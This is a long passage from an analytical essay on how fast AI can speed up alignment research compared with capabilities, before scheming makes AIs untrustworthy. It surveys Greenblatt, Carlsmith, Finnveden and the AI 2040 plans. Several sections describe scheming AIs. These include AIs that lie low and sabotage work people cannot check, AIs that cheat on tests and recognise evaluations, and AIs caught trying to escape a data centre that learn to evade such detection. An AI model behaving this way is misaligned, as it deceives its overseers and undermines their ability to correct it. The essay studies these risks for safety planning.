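These models probably still aren't schemers. Much of their misbehaviour is clumsy and serves the immediate task, which looks more like bad habits from training than a long-term plan. But a competent schemer would leave little trace, so this is better evidence about weaker models than about the ones to come. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic similarly considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

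### What a small error costs

Developers are therefore likely to be at least somewhat wrong about when the window closes, and a given error matters more the faster AI is improving.

Take the earlier example of a window with a span of two years, in which the capabilities speedup, c, rises from 2 to 10. At the halfway point, developers have 1.8 months left. If c had stayed at 2, they would have had six. If the window then closes three weeks sooner than they expect, they lose about 12% of the remaining time at the steady pace and about 38% at the accelerating pace.

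Noticing the closing point late is even worse. At a steady speedup of 2, AI advances by about six weeks of unaided progress in three weeks. If the speedup, c, passes 10 and keeps growing at the same rate, AI advances by about nine months of unaided progress in the same three weeks. The developers would discover that they had been relying on schemers considerably more capable than the last AIs they had reason to trust.

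Developers lose less time if they misjudge the capability level at which the window closes than if they misjudge the date. If the window closes a tenth of its capability range early, they lose only about eight days out of six months, because AI passes through the last levels so quickly. But those are the days when their AIs would have done the most work.

### Is there a usable window at all?

Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote the alignment roadmap for AI 2040, a scenario about how people might manage the arrival of superintelligence. They expect scheming to become a serious concern, and AI to become very useful for safety work, at about the point where AI triples research labour or can do virtually all of a fairly senior research engineer's job. Developers would therefore have to start guarding against scheming just as the AIs became very useful, even though those AIs might still be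 trustworthy.

Anthropic may already have reached this point. Under Greenblatt's formula, with a fixed supply of chips, a capabilities speedup of 1.7 corresponds to about 3.7 times the research labour. The lower estimate of 1.4, which attributes more of the progress to chips, corresponds to about 2.4 times.

Others think the window never opens. Carlsmith quotes Connor Leahy and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that plans to use AI to align AI contain an "ordering error", because people must solve alignment before they can use AI safely and effectively for that work. They think these plans leave out who would do the hard part.

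*Against Muddling Through*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, argues for this view in detail. Human instructions are full of conflicts and ambiguities, so a useful AI researcher must be good at working out what people really want and reconciling their competing aims. Such an AI would also be good at doing the same with its own aims. It would then spend the equivalent of years studying AI motives. If its aims differed from those of its developers, it would almost certainly notice and see that it could get more of what it wanted by taking control.

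On this view, partly aligning an AI doesn't help much. The series compares training against visible misbehaviour to fitting stronger lids on a drum as pressure builds inside. It estimates a 70% chance that any amount of AI thinking that is enough to solve alignment is also enough to outwit and defeat humanity.

Greenblatt replied in the comments that he meant a more modest kind of alignment, in which the AIs avoid scheming and really try to do what people intend, including on open-ended work that people can't easily check. They wouldn't have to share human values completely. He also asked why anyone should assume that the AIs would have misaligned goals. He thinks it reasonably likely that AIs of this kind wouldn't scheme by default, even after they understand their own motives better.

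Much of the disagreement is about whether the modest target is really easier. If getting even a weak AI to reliably pursue the intended aims requires a deep theory of how minds form goals, people would need most of the solution before AI could help. If ordinary training and testing are enough for AIs about as capable as human experts, there is a window. One commenter compared alignment to an excavation that might be all sand, which enough labour will eventually clear, or might have bedrock underneath. Thousands of AI researchers would help with the sand, but getting through the bedrock might need a breakthrough that none of them could make.

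### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith discusses a version of the pessimistic view that he calls "if science then scheming". It holds that any AI able to do serious science as well as top human experts would scheme by default. One argument is that such work requires the traits that make scheming possible, such as long-term goals. Another is that at some level of ability AIs will begin to reflect on what they really want and find that it conflicts with what people want.

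Carlsmith doubts that much alignment research needs such an AI. A research field can have a long-term goal without every worker sharing it, and an AI could carry out a series of short tasks, with people approving each step. He also notes that the pessimistic view implies strong predictions about which kinds of science AIs can do without scheming. Researchers can check these predictions as AIs take on more scientific work, but only if they can tell which AIs are scheming.

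Even if capable AIs did scheme by default, Carlsmith thinks people might detect and prevent it, partly with help from weaker AIs. His last resort is to get research out of AIs that are still scheming. This would work best for experiments and mathematical proofs that people can check thoroughly, because nobody could rely on a schemer's judgement about anything else. People can also combine the approaches, using non-agentic AIs for some of the work and closely checked AIs for the rest.

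He also expects somebody to have AIs capable of expert-level alignment research before people lose control. An AI able to take over could probably do this research, since it would eventually have to align its own successors. The difficulty is getting AIs to do it safely while people are still in charge.

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith places a large burden of proof on anyone who wants to rely only on human research or a long pause. He worries that a sustained global pause would be very hard to achieve, and thinks it would be foolish to give up AI, the most powerful tool available, before seriously trying to use it.

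Carlsmith's case is strongest for short tasks with results that people can check. It is weaker for an AI that runs a whole research programme for months, makes its own plans and decides what matters, because that AI would have most of the traits that scheming requires. This is a problem for the speedup ratio, because speeding up alignment research enormously would require developers to let AIs work for long stretches without waiting for people, which is where his reply to the pessimists is weakest.

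In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that there will be no clear window between the arrival of AI that can do expert-level machine-learning research on its own and the widespread use of powerful AI agents, because AI's abilities and its spread through the economy are both uneven. He also doubts that safety depends on one brilliant idea that an AI scientist might discover, and expects it to require several layers of defence and a lot of work before and after release. If he is right, an AI workforce can still be very useful, but companies can't postpone safety work until it arrives.

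### Sabotage or merely poor work?

The AI 2040 roadmap names five situations that developers might find themselves in:

| Situation | Are the AIs scheming? | What developers see |
|---|---|---|
| Easyland | No | No serious problems, and good reason to rule out scheming |
| Hackistan | No | AIs that fairly obviously cheat to get good scores, and are hard to cure of it |
| Slopolis | No | Work that looks good but is poor, on questions people can't easily check |
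| Schemeria | Yes | AIs that people keep catching in the act, without being able to stop them scheming |
| Lurkville | Yes | No clear sign of scheming, because the AIs are lying low |

The window is open in Easyland, Hackistan and Slopolis, because the AIs there have no hidden plan. But the AIs in Slopolis would speed up alignment research much less than their output suggested, because even honest research can contain systematic errors that nobody detects, as UK AISI warns.

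Lurkville is the hardest to identify. It looks like Easyland if its AIs do good work on everything people can check. If they also sabotage work people can't check, it looks like Slopolis, because an honest AI could easily be worse at such work too when developers have less to train it on.

Developers in Lurkville who thought they were in Slopolis might try to improve their AIs' judgement and then give them more of the hard conceptual work. That would make schemers more capable and put them in charge of the most important research. If developers wrongly thought they were in Lurkville, they would spend much of the window watching honest AIs for sabotage.

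Developers could also turn Schemeria into Lurkville. If they catch an AI trying to escape from a data centre and train it not to, it may learn only to avoid that particular opportunity. The roadmap warns that such training can make further cases harder to catch and teach the AI about the defences, though it may be worth doing in an emergency. If a company catches an AI scheming, the roadmap recommends that it reconsider how it is using the AI, inform the public and keep records that outsiders can verify. Ideally, the company would also keep the AI from learning that it was caught.

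One reader proposed two more situations. In the first, an AI's aims diverge from human aims only when it pursues them very hard. In the second, an AI's aims conflict badly with human aims, but it isn't coherent or far-sighted enough to realise it. Better reasoning would fix poor work in Slopolis, but in the second situation it could lead the AI to start scheming.

Current models fit Hackistan and Slopolis fairly well, since they cheat on tests, sometimes obviously, and people have trouble judging their conceptual work. They also recognise many tests, so developers can't completely rule out Lurkville.

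### Can each generation align the next?

So far we have treated the window span, W, as fixed, but AIs inside the window can widen it by doing research that prevents scheming. In the best case the window never closes, because trusted AIs align somewhat more capable AIs, which then align their own successors. Anthropic took a small step of this kind in an experiment where Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8.

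Renewing the window reduces how much work has to be done at once. The plan in the original example needed a speedup ratio of 5. If keeping AIs trustworthy through the next year of capability progress took only 1.5 years of work, a ratio of 1.5 would be enough, as long as it held in every generation. The total amount of work might be just as large, but later, faster AIs would do most of it.

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny examine this hope in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. They focus mainly on what happens after a handoff, when AIs also deal with outside dangers and make strategic decisions. They say AIs are in a "Basin of Good Deference" if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make sure the AIs they build are more so. The starting AIs needn't be perfect, because they would work on correcting their own faults.

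If each generation of AI has an independent 2% chance of producing an untrustworthy successor, every extra generation adds serious risk, and the chance of getting through ten is about 82%. If each generation also learns enough to halve the next one's chance of failure, from 2% to 1% and so on, the chance of getting through all ten is about 96%.

To be in the basin, AIs need good intentions and must also do well at work that gives little feedback, such as foreseeing new safety problems, judging philosophical arguments and deciding when to advance capabilities. People could do some of this work at first, for instance by making the strategic decisions while AIs run the research, until later AIs can take over those decisions too. In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of its authors agreed that making AIs philosophically competent enough may be very difficult and may not happen by default.

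Greenblatt and Stastny recommend handing off to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, and not much better than top human experts. Such AIs are less likely to scheme than more capable ones and are easier to oversee, yet they could still work more than 30 times as fast as people. Improving AIs' conceptual reasoning without making them much more capable in general would let developers hand off to weaker AIs, so the window would open sooner. Some of that improvement would probably also make the AIs better at scheming, but an AI that reached the same standard of conceptual work through general progress might well be even better at it.

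Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but unsure how it works or how hard it is to reach. If it doesn't exist, AIs could still help with other work, but people couldn't leave them to keep each new generation trustworthy and would need another solution, such as a decades-long pause.

### The deference-goodness tax

Keeping successors in the basin takes effort that could have gone into making them more capable. Greenblatt and Stastny's "deference-goodness tax" is this effort divided by the research effort needed to reach the same level of capability. If the AIs need one hour of safety work for every four hours of capabilities work, the tax is 25%. It could be close to zero if people had already found methods that work for much more capable AIs, or 1,000% if safety took ten times as much effort as capabilities. The lab in the earlier model, which puts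 half its compute into capabilities and 5% into safety, has enough safety compute for a tax of 10%.

A developer pays the tax in time. If reaching some level of capability takes T months with all effort on capabilities, and progress is proportional to effort, a tax of τ adds τT months. A rival that ignores safety doesn't lose this time, so the leader needs at least that much lead, or some way to slow the rival down. This invented example has progress speeding up over three stages:

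| Stage | Time without the tax | If the tax falls | Lead used | If the tax rises | Lead used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 months | 30% | 0.6 months | 30% | 0.6 months |
| Middle | 1 month | 20% | 0.2 months | 100% | 1 month |
| Late | 0.5 months | 10% | 0.05 months | 1,000% | 5 months |
| **Total** | **3.5 months** | | **0.85 months** | | **6.6 months** |

Greenblatt and Stastny expect the tax to become small eventually, because they think some methods for staying in the basin will keep working as AI improves. They also expect extra thinking to help this work more than it helps capabilities research, which depends more on computing power. As AI progresses, labour becomes abundant and chips remain relatively scarce, so the safety work should get cheaper by comparison.

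If the labour exponents are 0.8 for alignment and 0.55 for capabilities, as in the earlier example, and the supply of chips is fixed, ten times the labour would cut a tax of 50% to about 28%. A hundred times would cut it to about 16%.

This calculation holds the difficulty of the safety work constant, but more capable AIs may be harder to align. It also assumes that extra AI labour is useful. If the main obstacle is that nobody can tell good conceptual work from bad, running a hundred times as many AIs could produce many more unconvincing arguments without lowering the tax. Greenblatt and Stastny accept that keeping successors trustworthy might stay hard in every generation. They also warn that if the AIs can't measure their own trustworthiness well, they won't know how much effort to put into it.

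### Over 90%, after a good start

Greenblatt and Stastny tentatively estimate that, given a good start, the AIs would have an over 90% chance of managing the risks successfully, even with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. At 30 times human speed, each AI would get through two and a half years of work in that month, and a company could run many of them. The AIs could also gain time by negotiating with rival developers or countries, arguing for new policies, sabotaging foreign adversaries, or giving other developers better alignment methods.

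The estimate assumes the hardest part is over, because "a good start" means that the first AIs to take charge are already aligned, wise and capable enough. Greenblatt and Stastny also mostly assume that people have dealt with scheming separately, and that nothing else makes the tests badly misleading. They set aside poisoned training data, outsiders hijacking the AIs, and AIs that behave differently because they know someone is testing them. The system cards of 2026 give reason to doubt that the last of these can be set aside.

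The plan works only if all of this goes right. If there were a 70% chance that the AIs weren't scheming, a 60% chance that non-scheming AIs were otherwise ready, and a 90% chance of success after that, the overall chance would be about 38%. The first two figures are made up to illustrate how much of the risk the 90% estimate can leave out. Greenblatt and Stastny think that handing off in a rush poses huge risks, and would much prefer to buy more time.

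In another discussion, Greenblatt's "really stupid guess" was that the AIs would succeed if more than 100,000 of them could work for the equivalent of 20 years before AI became much more capable than the AIs that first took over. He described this as somewhat more conservative than his actual view. At 30 times human speed, 20 years of work takes eight months. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because the AIs would have the rest of the takeoff as well as the month of lead, and later generations might work faster. But if the takeoff were very short, a month might not be nearly enough.

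Developers probably won't know how much of their lead their AIs will need after the handoff. If they spend most of it beforehand, checking for scheming and improving the AIs, the AIs may have too little time left to keep their successors trustworthy. But the less time they spend on this work, the more likely they are to hand control to AIs that were never in the basin.

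## What speedups do published plans depend on?

Published safety plans differ most in what a developer does with capabilities research while its AIs work on alignment. The developer can keep advancing capabilities, pause, or hand the whole problem to its AIs as early as possible. Each choice depends on a different speedup.

A developer that keeps advancing capabilities needs a high ratio of alignment speedup (a) to capabilities speedup (c). Once it pauses, its own c no longer matters. The alignment work it gets done equals a times the length of the pause, which can last only until a rival catches up, unless the rival pauses too. A developer that hands alignment research over to AI early expects the pause to be too short for people to check everything, so it needs a very large a with very little human checking.

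Most plans combine these approaches by advancing for a time and then stopping or handing over. Few plans are written in terms of a and c, so working out which speedup a plan depends on usually takes some inference.

### What a month of lead buys

In 2023 Lukas Finnveden, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much research a pause could produce. He imagined a cautious coalition of developers X months ahead of everyone else. The coalition advances as fast as its competitors until going further would carry a significant risk of an AI takeover, then stops and puts all its effort into alignment.

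The lead stays at least X months long if nothing leaks and rivals pass through each level of capability no faster than the coalition did. A rival that repeats the coalition's progress three months later is always three months behind, even if both are accelerating and the gap in capability is widening.

Finnveden then worked out what the coalition could do with each month:

1. The coalition trains a language model for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023. Copies of the finished model, running on the same chips, produce about 23 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per second.
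2. Every 100 tokens do as much for alignment as one second of a human researcher's work.
3. Each AI researcher consists of ten parallel streams of text, and each stream produces 50 tokens per second. That makes 500 tokens per second, or five seconds of human work every second.
4. AIs work around the clock and people work about eight hours a day, so each AI researcher does 15 months of human work per month.

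He concluded that each month of lead would buy 15,000 researchers working for 15 months.

The token count is about right. A model with the usual balance of size and training data would have about 11 trillion parameters, and standard rules of thumb for the compute needed to run it give a little over 20 million tokens per second. But the number of researchers is too low by a factor of three. At 500 tokens per second each, 23 million tokens per second is enough for 46,000 researchers. Finnveden divided the AIs' total output by 15, a speed that includes their longer working day, but he left the longer day out of the total. Correcting this raises the research done in a month of lead from about 19,000 years to about 57,500.

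Tripling the number of researchers less than triples progress. Suppose the field has 1,000 human researchers without AI, and progress rises with the number of researchers to the power of 0.4 to 0.6, the made-up exponents from the earlier example. The corrected figures then give an alignment speedup of about 70 to 150, and the original ones about 45 to 75. The plan in the first worked example had 8 years of work left when the pause began. At the corrected speedups, that work would take three to six weeks.

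All of this assumes that no work has to wait for people or slow experiments. If human review limited the speedup to a factor of 10, as in the earlier example, the same 8 years of work would take at least 9.6 months. Finnveden himself notes that human supervisors may be too slow or too few. How much the AIs can do without human review therefore matters far more than whether there are 15,000 or 46,000 of them.

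He also says he more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens. If the real figure were 1,000, a month of lead would produce a tenth as much research. If someone stole the model, the coalition would lose its whole lead at once and would mainly have helped less careful developers. Even without theft, the coalition might need to sell access to its AI to pay for training, which would probably reveal something about how it built the system.

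If the coalition trained a later model with a thousand times as much computing power, over four months instead of twelve, Finnveden's method would give about 100 times as many researchers, or 4.6 million after the correction. He still finds it scary to rely on any of this and thinks a collective slowdown would be much safer.

### The case for an early handoff

In 2026 a reader of Ryan Greenblatt's work put rough numbers on his case for handing over early. Suppose a reckless rival is three months away from an intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI software faster and faster. In response, a responsible company would have to build extremely powerful AI safely, which might take the equivalent of 25 to 125 years of research. Doing that in three months would require a speedup of 100 to 500 times.

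The reader thinks that methods for helping people supervise AI might speed up work by about 10 times, but not 100, because checking difficult conceptual work is roughly as hard as doing it. At 10 times the usual speed, three months yields only two and a half years of work, so the company should let its AIs work without waiting for people.

The division is correct, but the inputs are guesses. The reader admits that the range of 100 to 500 isn't derived from anything, and that human oversight might be compatible with the plan if the company needed only a tenfold speedup. The workload also isn't quite the same as the required alignment work, A, because it includes tasks like negotiating with the rival and dealing with governments.

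The reader also explains where such a large speedup could come from. AIs might think 50 times as fast as people. Going from 1,000 human researchers to 100,000 AI ones might add a factor of 10 to 20, and working around the clock a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give a speedup of 1,500 to 3,000. But a few slow steps would bring it below 500, because a speedup of 500 requires that no more than about 0.2% of the work stay at its old speed.

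Greenblatt himself puts less weight on raw speed. In their post for Redwood Research, he and Julian Stastny consider whether a company should wait for smarter AIs that could work 500 times as fast as people instead of 20 times. They mostly dismiss the idea because the bottleneck in either case would be the time people need to make the handoff safe, which is at least a few months.

Whether that is right depends on how much work the AIs have left. AIs that are 20 times as fast would finish one year's worth in 18 days, so waiting for faster ones would save little. But they would need 15 months for 25 years' worth, which is far longer than the preparation. The argument therefore works best if the first AIs have a fairly small job, such as building faster, trustworthy successors. Greenblatt and Stastny do expect the first AIs to decide whether to hand over to more capable ones.

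### How delay can force a company to build riskier models

The case for handing over early also includes a warning about putting it off. Suppose a company has a six-month lead and 25 years' worth of work for its AIs, which can work 60 times as fast as people but do none of it until the handoff. They need five months, so the company has one month for testing. If it spends three months on testing instead, its AIs are no longer fast enough, and it has to train stronger ones:

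| Time since the company stopped to test | Lead left | Speedup needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5 months | 60 |
| 3 months | 3 months | 100 |
| 4 months, after training a stronger model | 2 months | 150 |
| 5 months, after training another | 1 month | 300 |

The company catches up after the first extra month of training only if the new model is at least 2.5 times as fast as the old one. Even then, it has no time to test the new model, which is more capable and may be more likely to scheme.

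A company could avoid this trap by deciding in advance how much of its lead to use for testing. But handing over sooner has a drawback that isn't included in the numbers. The reader points out that the rival might stumble or governments might intervene, and a company that hands over to schemers after one month loses the chance to benefit from anything that would have happened in the next five months.

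Greenblatt and Stastny worry that companies will be biased against handing over to AIs because it sounds scarier than building a slightly better model. Companies may therefore keep improving their AIs while putting off the work that would make a handoff safe.

### The AI 2040 roadmap

Greenblatt and Larsen's alignment roadmap for AI 2040 uses all of these approaches in turn. It is a plan for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months, and it has four phases:

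- **Preparation** lasts until AIs roughly triple research labour.
- **Mitigation and elicitation** comes next. The company keeps advancing capabilities while it guards against scheming and gets as much safety work as it can from its AIs.
- **The pause** begins when AIs reach the lowest level of general capability that would permit a handoff. The company spends most of its lead making them trustworthy and improving their work on questions that people can't easily check.
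- **After the handoff**, the AIs run the project and use the rest of the lead.

AIs at the stopping point have to be capable enough to automate both AI research and continuing safety work, at least after some narrow improvements. Pausing earlier would mean using the lead on weaker AIs that do less alignment research per month. Going further would add risk and probably not produce much more research, because Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to be the bottleneck by then. People would have to hold back smarter AIs until they understood the work well enough to trust it.

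The same reasoning suggests when to stop at a different point. A company that can't contain its AIs at the planned stopping point might pause sooner, although the roadmap accepts some of that risk to save time for later. A company with an unusually long lead has time for an earlier pause as well as the planned one. If the AIs' ability is the bottleneck in safety research, and people can still control stronger AIs, it makes sense to go further before pausing.

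The plan can't rely on the speedup ratio alone. Greenblatt expects safety research to go about three times as fast, on average, while research labour rises from 3 to 15 times its unaided level. In one estimate, he raises the speedup of capabilities research to the power of 0.6, which gives an alignment speedup (a) of 1.9 at the start of that period and 5.1 at the end. If the 3 and 15 both refer to labour, his formula for capability progress gives a capabilities speedup (c) of about 1.6 at the start and 3.3 at the end, with a fixed supply of chips. The ratio a/c would then be only about 1.2 to 1.5, and lower if the company kept adding chips. The earlier example assumed a ratio of 5, so a company with this much lower ratio would need the pause.

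The pause may not produce decades of research either. Larsen's 80% range for the speedup of AI research at the stopping point is 5 to 100 times. If the alignment speedup were still that number raised to the power of 0.6, alignment research would go 2.6 to 16 times as fast, and a six-month pause would yield 1.3 to 8 years' worth of work. Even these estimates may be too high, because Greenblatt expects safety research to lag further behind at that stage. The company would have to hand the remaining research to the AIs and hope that a few years' worth of work had made that safe.

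Greenblatt and Larsen write that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover", and they recommend the plan only for a company that can't get more time. They expect companies to do something less reasonable in practice, building more capable AIs too quickly and losing track of the research without ever choosing to hand it over.

Greenblatt and Larsen also discuss a company that stops its capabilities research and lets rivals overtake it. Its researchers could then keep working on alignment for as long as they had money and chips, even if the company's lead had been short. But their research would help only if the new leader used it, and Greenblatt and Larsen think a chief executive is quite unlikely to agree to fall behind.

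### How much time Plans A to E allow

The roadmap builds on *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), which sorts plans by how much political will they need and how much time they allow for safety work. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and allows about ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power, and in Plan E almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

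Applying the earlier guess of 25 to 125 years of work to these lead times shows how much they matter:

| Plan | Lead time | Speedup needed for 25 years of work | Speedup needed for 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 years | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| B | 1 to 3 years | 8 to 25 | 42 to 125 |
| C | 2 to 9 months | 33 to 150 | 167 to 750 |

If human oversight limits the speedup to about 10 times, Plan A can cover most of this range with people still checking the work. Plan B can cover only the low end, and that would take most of its three years. Plan C can't cover any of it without a handoff. The requirement of 100 to 500 times therefore comes largely from having only three months.

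Plan D doesn't appear in the table because the team has no power to stop capabilities research. The plan depends on the speedup ratio. The rest of the company is working to raise c, and only a small share of the computing power is available to raise a.

*What's the short timeline plan?* asks for the best advice to give a lab that expects to build human-level AI by 2027 and won't accept a delay of more than three months. With a tenfold speedup, a three-month delay would give the lab two and a half years' worth of alignment work. That would be useful if the remaining problems were fairly small, but it would be too little for any plan in which people supervise decades' worth of research.

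Greenblatt estimates that the risk of AI takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. Extra time can't explain the whole difference, because a world where Plan A happens also has governments that take the risk seriously and much more money for safety. Dividing the drop in risk by the number of extra months therefore wouldn't show how much each month reduces the risk. Greenblatt also concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, even though Plan A is the safest.

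### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a scenario in which the US and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence brings.

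The agreement first slows capabilities research and later pauses it. Both countries locate almost all AI chips, move them to data centres that the other side can inspect, and ban rapid intelligence explosions. They set a limit on how capable AI may be and raise it together. In the model's terms, the agreement holds c down and lets a increase. One reader of the announcement described the plan as slowing down "only insofar as it allows alignment research to outpace general AI research".

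If a treaty kept c at 1 while AI made alignment research five times as fast, the ratio would be 5. With the numbers from the first worked example, developers would take two years to cross the window, long enough to finish the 10 years of alignment work without a pause. If c were 10, alignment research would have to go 50 times as fast to reach the same ratio.

The pause comes in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the top human experts. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes spending about ten years at that level, using the AIs to solve alignment and other problems. The scenario's dates leave only about five years before 2040, although the pause can continue if alignment isn't solved by then. A tenfold speedup would produce 50 years' worth of work in five years, or 100 in ten, so the plan could succeed without an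 enormous alignment speedup.

The plan's supporters still expect a speedup. Alexander writes about putting tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says a decade of purely human research probably wouldn't be enough. But he finds it plausible that a billion honest, expert-level AIs, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could solve the problem in a few years.

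Kokotajlo is confident that three months wouldn't be enough. Misaligned AIs might hide their aims until it was too late, and developers might have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and repeat training runs with a different design. This is his judgement, not a calculation, but adding more AI researchers can't easily remove the delay from repeating training runs.

### Why the slowdown can't last forever

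Alexander gives several reasons to finish within a decade or two. Treaties tend to break down, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. In the scenario, inspectors would miss an estimated 1.5% of existing chips. A country could use those chips for a secret project, which might produce an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would make dangerous AI possible on smaller computers that are easier to hide.

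A treaty that collapses could leave the world worse off than no treaty. 80,000 Hours reports Kokotajlo's warning that, by the time it collapsed, countries might have 10 or even 100 times as many chips as when they agreed to slow down. Under Greenblatt's formula, that much extra computing power for experiments would make AI research about 3 to 8 times as fast, not counting the extra AI researchers it could run. Any remaining window would then pass much faster than it would have before the treaty. To prevent this, the plan includes ways for each side to destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement fails.

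The plan also requires developers to publish how they train their AIs, so that outsiders can find dangerous practices and safety researchers can build on each other's results. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that this would spread discoveries of more efficient algorithms until someone could build superintelligence on modest hardware, and favored restricting what researchers may publish. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to a stricter plan if there was enough political will. Another reader pointed out that Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress.

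The ratio depends on how much openness helps alignment research compared with capabilities research. The treaty should favor alignment research while it holds, because developers can't freely use what they learn to build stronger AI. If it collapses, everyone will have the published discoveries as well as the extra chips.

Kokotajlo puts the risk of a total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A. Greenblatt's figure is 7%, but it covers only AI takeover. The scenario gives the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo expects that in reality people won't solve these problems in time.

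Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts Plan A for a different reason. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* as saying that people working with AIs on alignment will probably settle on wrong answers. If so, ten years of rapid research could leave most of the required work unfinished. Soares prefers a complete shutdown, which the scenario calls Plan S, but he thinks Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. Plan A's authors are sympathetic to a shutdown but think it would be unstable and hard to get governments to accept.

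### Does racing for a lead help?

A company that can't get an international agreement needs a lead to pause, and it might race to get that lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this defeats the purpose, because racing leaves less time and less AI labour for safety research.

They also acknowledge the best counterargument, which is that alignment research needs advanced AI to study and to do the work. A developer that slows down gets those AIs later. Finnveden's calculation partly supports this, because the coalition gets its huge research workforce only by staying ahead until its AIs are very productive.

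Suppose two companies enter a two-year window together, both with a c of 5, and AI makes alignment research ten times as fast. Each crosses the window in 4.8 months and does 4 years' worth of alignment work. Now suppose one of them doubles its pace by spending more, without making its AIs any better at alignment research at a given level of capability. It crosses in 2.4 months and does only 2 years' worth of alignment work, but it finishes 2.4 months ahead of its rival. If it pauses until the rival catches up, it does another 2 years' worth, for the same total of 4.

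So in this example, racing produces as much alignment work as not racing if the lead lasts and the company spends all of it on alignment. It produces more if the AIs at the end of the window are better researchers than the earlier ones. If they speed up alignment research 20 times, for example, the pause yields 4 years' worth of work, for a total of 6. But if the rival speeds up too, or steals the model, or the company never pauses, the total is only 2. With these numbers, racing increases the expected amount of alignment work only if the company has a better than even chance of both keeping its lead and using it for alignment.

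There are good reasons to doubt that the chance is so high. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that AI companies can't currently stop a determined state from stealing their models. Rivals can also copy a leading model by training on its answers, and a country that fears falling far behind might resort to sabotage or even a military attack. Racing also makes others more likely to race. A company under this pressure may find it hard to stop, and tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use if the developer will go ahead whatever the results.

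The case is better for a company that already has a lead and only wants to keep it. It doesn't have to start a race, and slowing down early would mean using up its lead while its AIs are weaker. Finnveden and the roadmap both address this situation, and their arguments don't show that a company without a lead should try to get one.

A leader may also lose less by slowing down than it thinks. If a rival makes progress mainly by copying or stealing from the leader, the rival slows down when the leader does. According to the roadmap, the leader then loses basically nothing by slowing down early. Similarly, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he thinks Chinese AI progress depends largely on American progress, so the US could regulate its own companies first, slow both countries down, and then invite China to match its rules.

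## How much delay is needed if nobody knows how productive safety research is?

Any plan that relies on a lead assumes that a month of delay adds a certain amount of safety, but nobody has measured how much. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a model around this unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In the model, a government wants to make two promises about AI development. A risk ceiling limits the chance, in any month, that people permanently lose control of AI. A development deadline limits how late each level of capability may arrive, so that a rival can't overtake.

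The government has to write its rules before it knows how productive safety research is. If the research is productive, a short delay can be enough to stay under the ceiling and meet the deadline. Otherwise, staying under the ceiling may take years, which would miss the deadline.

### How the model works

The model covers the takeoff period, during which capability, F, rises from 0 to 1. A developer divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research, which includes alignment research and testing. Total computing power, K, doubles every six months whatever the developer does.

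If capabilities research gets a share x of the computing power, capability advances at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

Here φ(F) is the research productivity of AI with capability F. It rises tenfold over the takeoff period, because better models do better research. Because of the square root, quadrupling the computing power only doubles the pace.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S. If it gets a share s of the computing power, knowledge grows at the rate

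dS/dt = σ × [0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05)]

The yield, σ, is the knowledge gained in a month when safety research gets its usual 5% of computing power. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, because developers also learn from models they have already deployed. The other half has diminishing returns, so giving safety research all the computing power, 20 times its usual share, makes total learning only 2.74 times as fast.

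Knowledge then reduces the monthly risk:

monthly risk = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The first term, h, is the danger of having AI of a given capability in use, and it adds up month by month. The second term is the danger from training a stronger system, and its total over the whole takeoff depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Both terms halve each time S rises by 0.69. Slowing down therefore gives developers more time to learn, but it also exposes people to each dangerous system for longer.

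### Why productivity must be at least 0.57

Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project, including its estimate that takeoff at full speed would last 18 months. In the group's example, that takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped. Gan therefore allows 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months.

Gan estimates the productivity of safety research from another of the group's judgments, that a system of outside risk assessments and government limits would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this cut as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. For a pause to have that effect, a month of safety research at its usual share must remove 8.3% of all later danger. Gan calls this rate the fitted productivity and expresses other possible rates as fractions of it.

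The ceiling is a risk of 0.0492 a month for three leading companies combined, or about a 4.8% chance of catastrophe each month. Without any safety knowledge, merely having the final AI in use would carry a risk of 2.82 a month, high enough to cause a catastrophe within 11 days on average. That is 57 times the ceiling. The minimum productivity follows in four steps:

1. Reducing the risk by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
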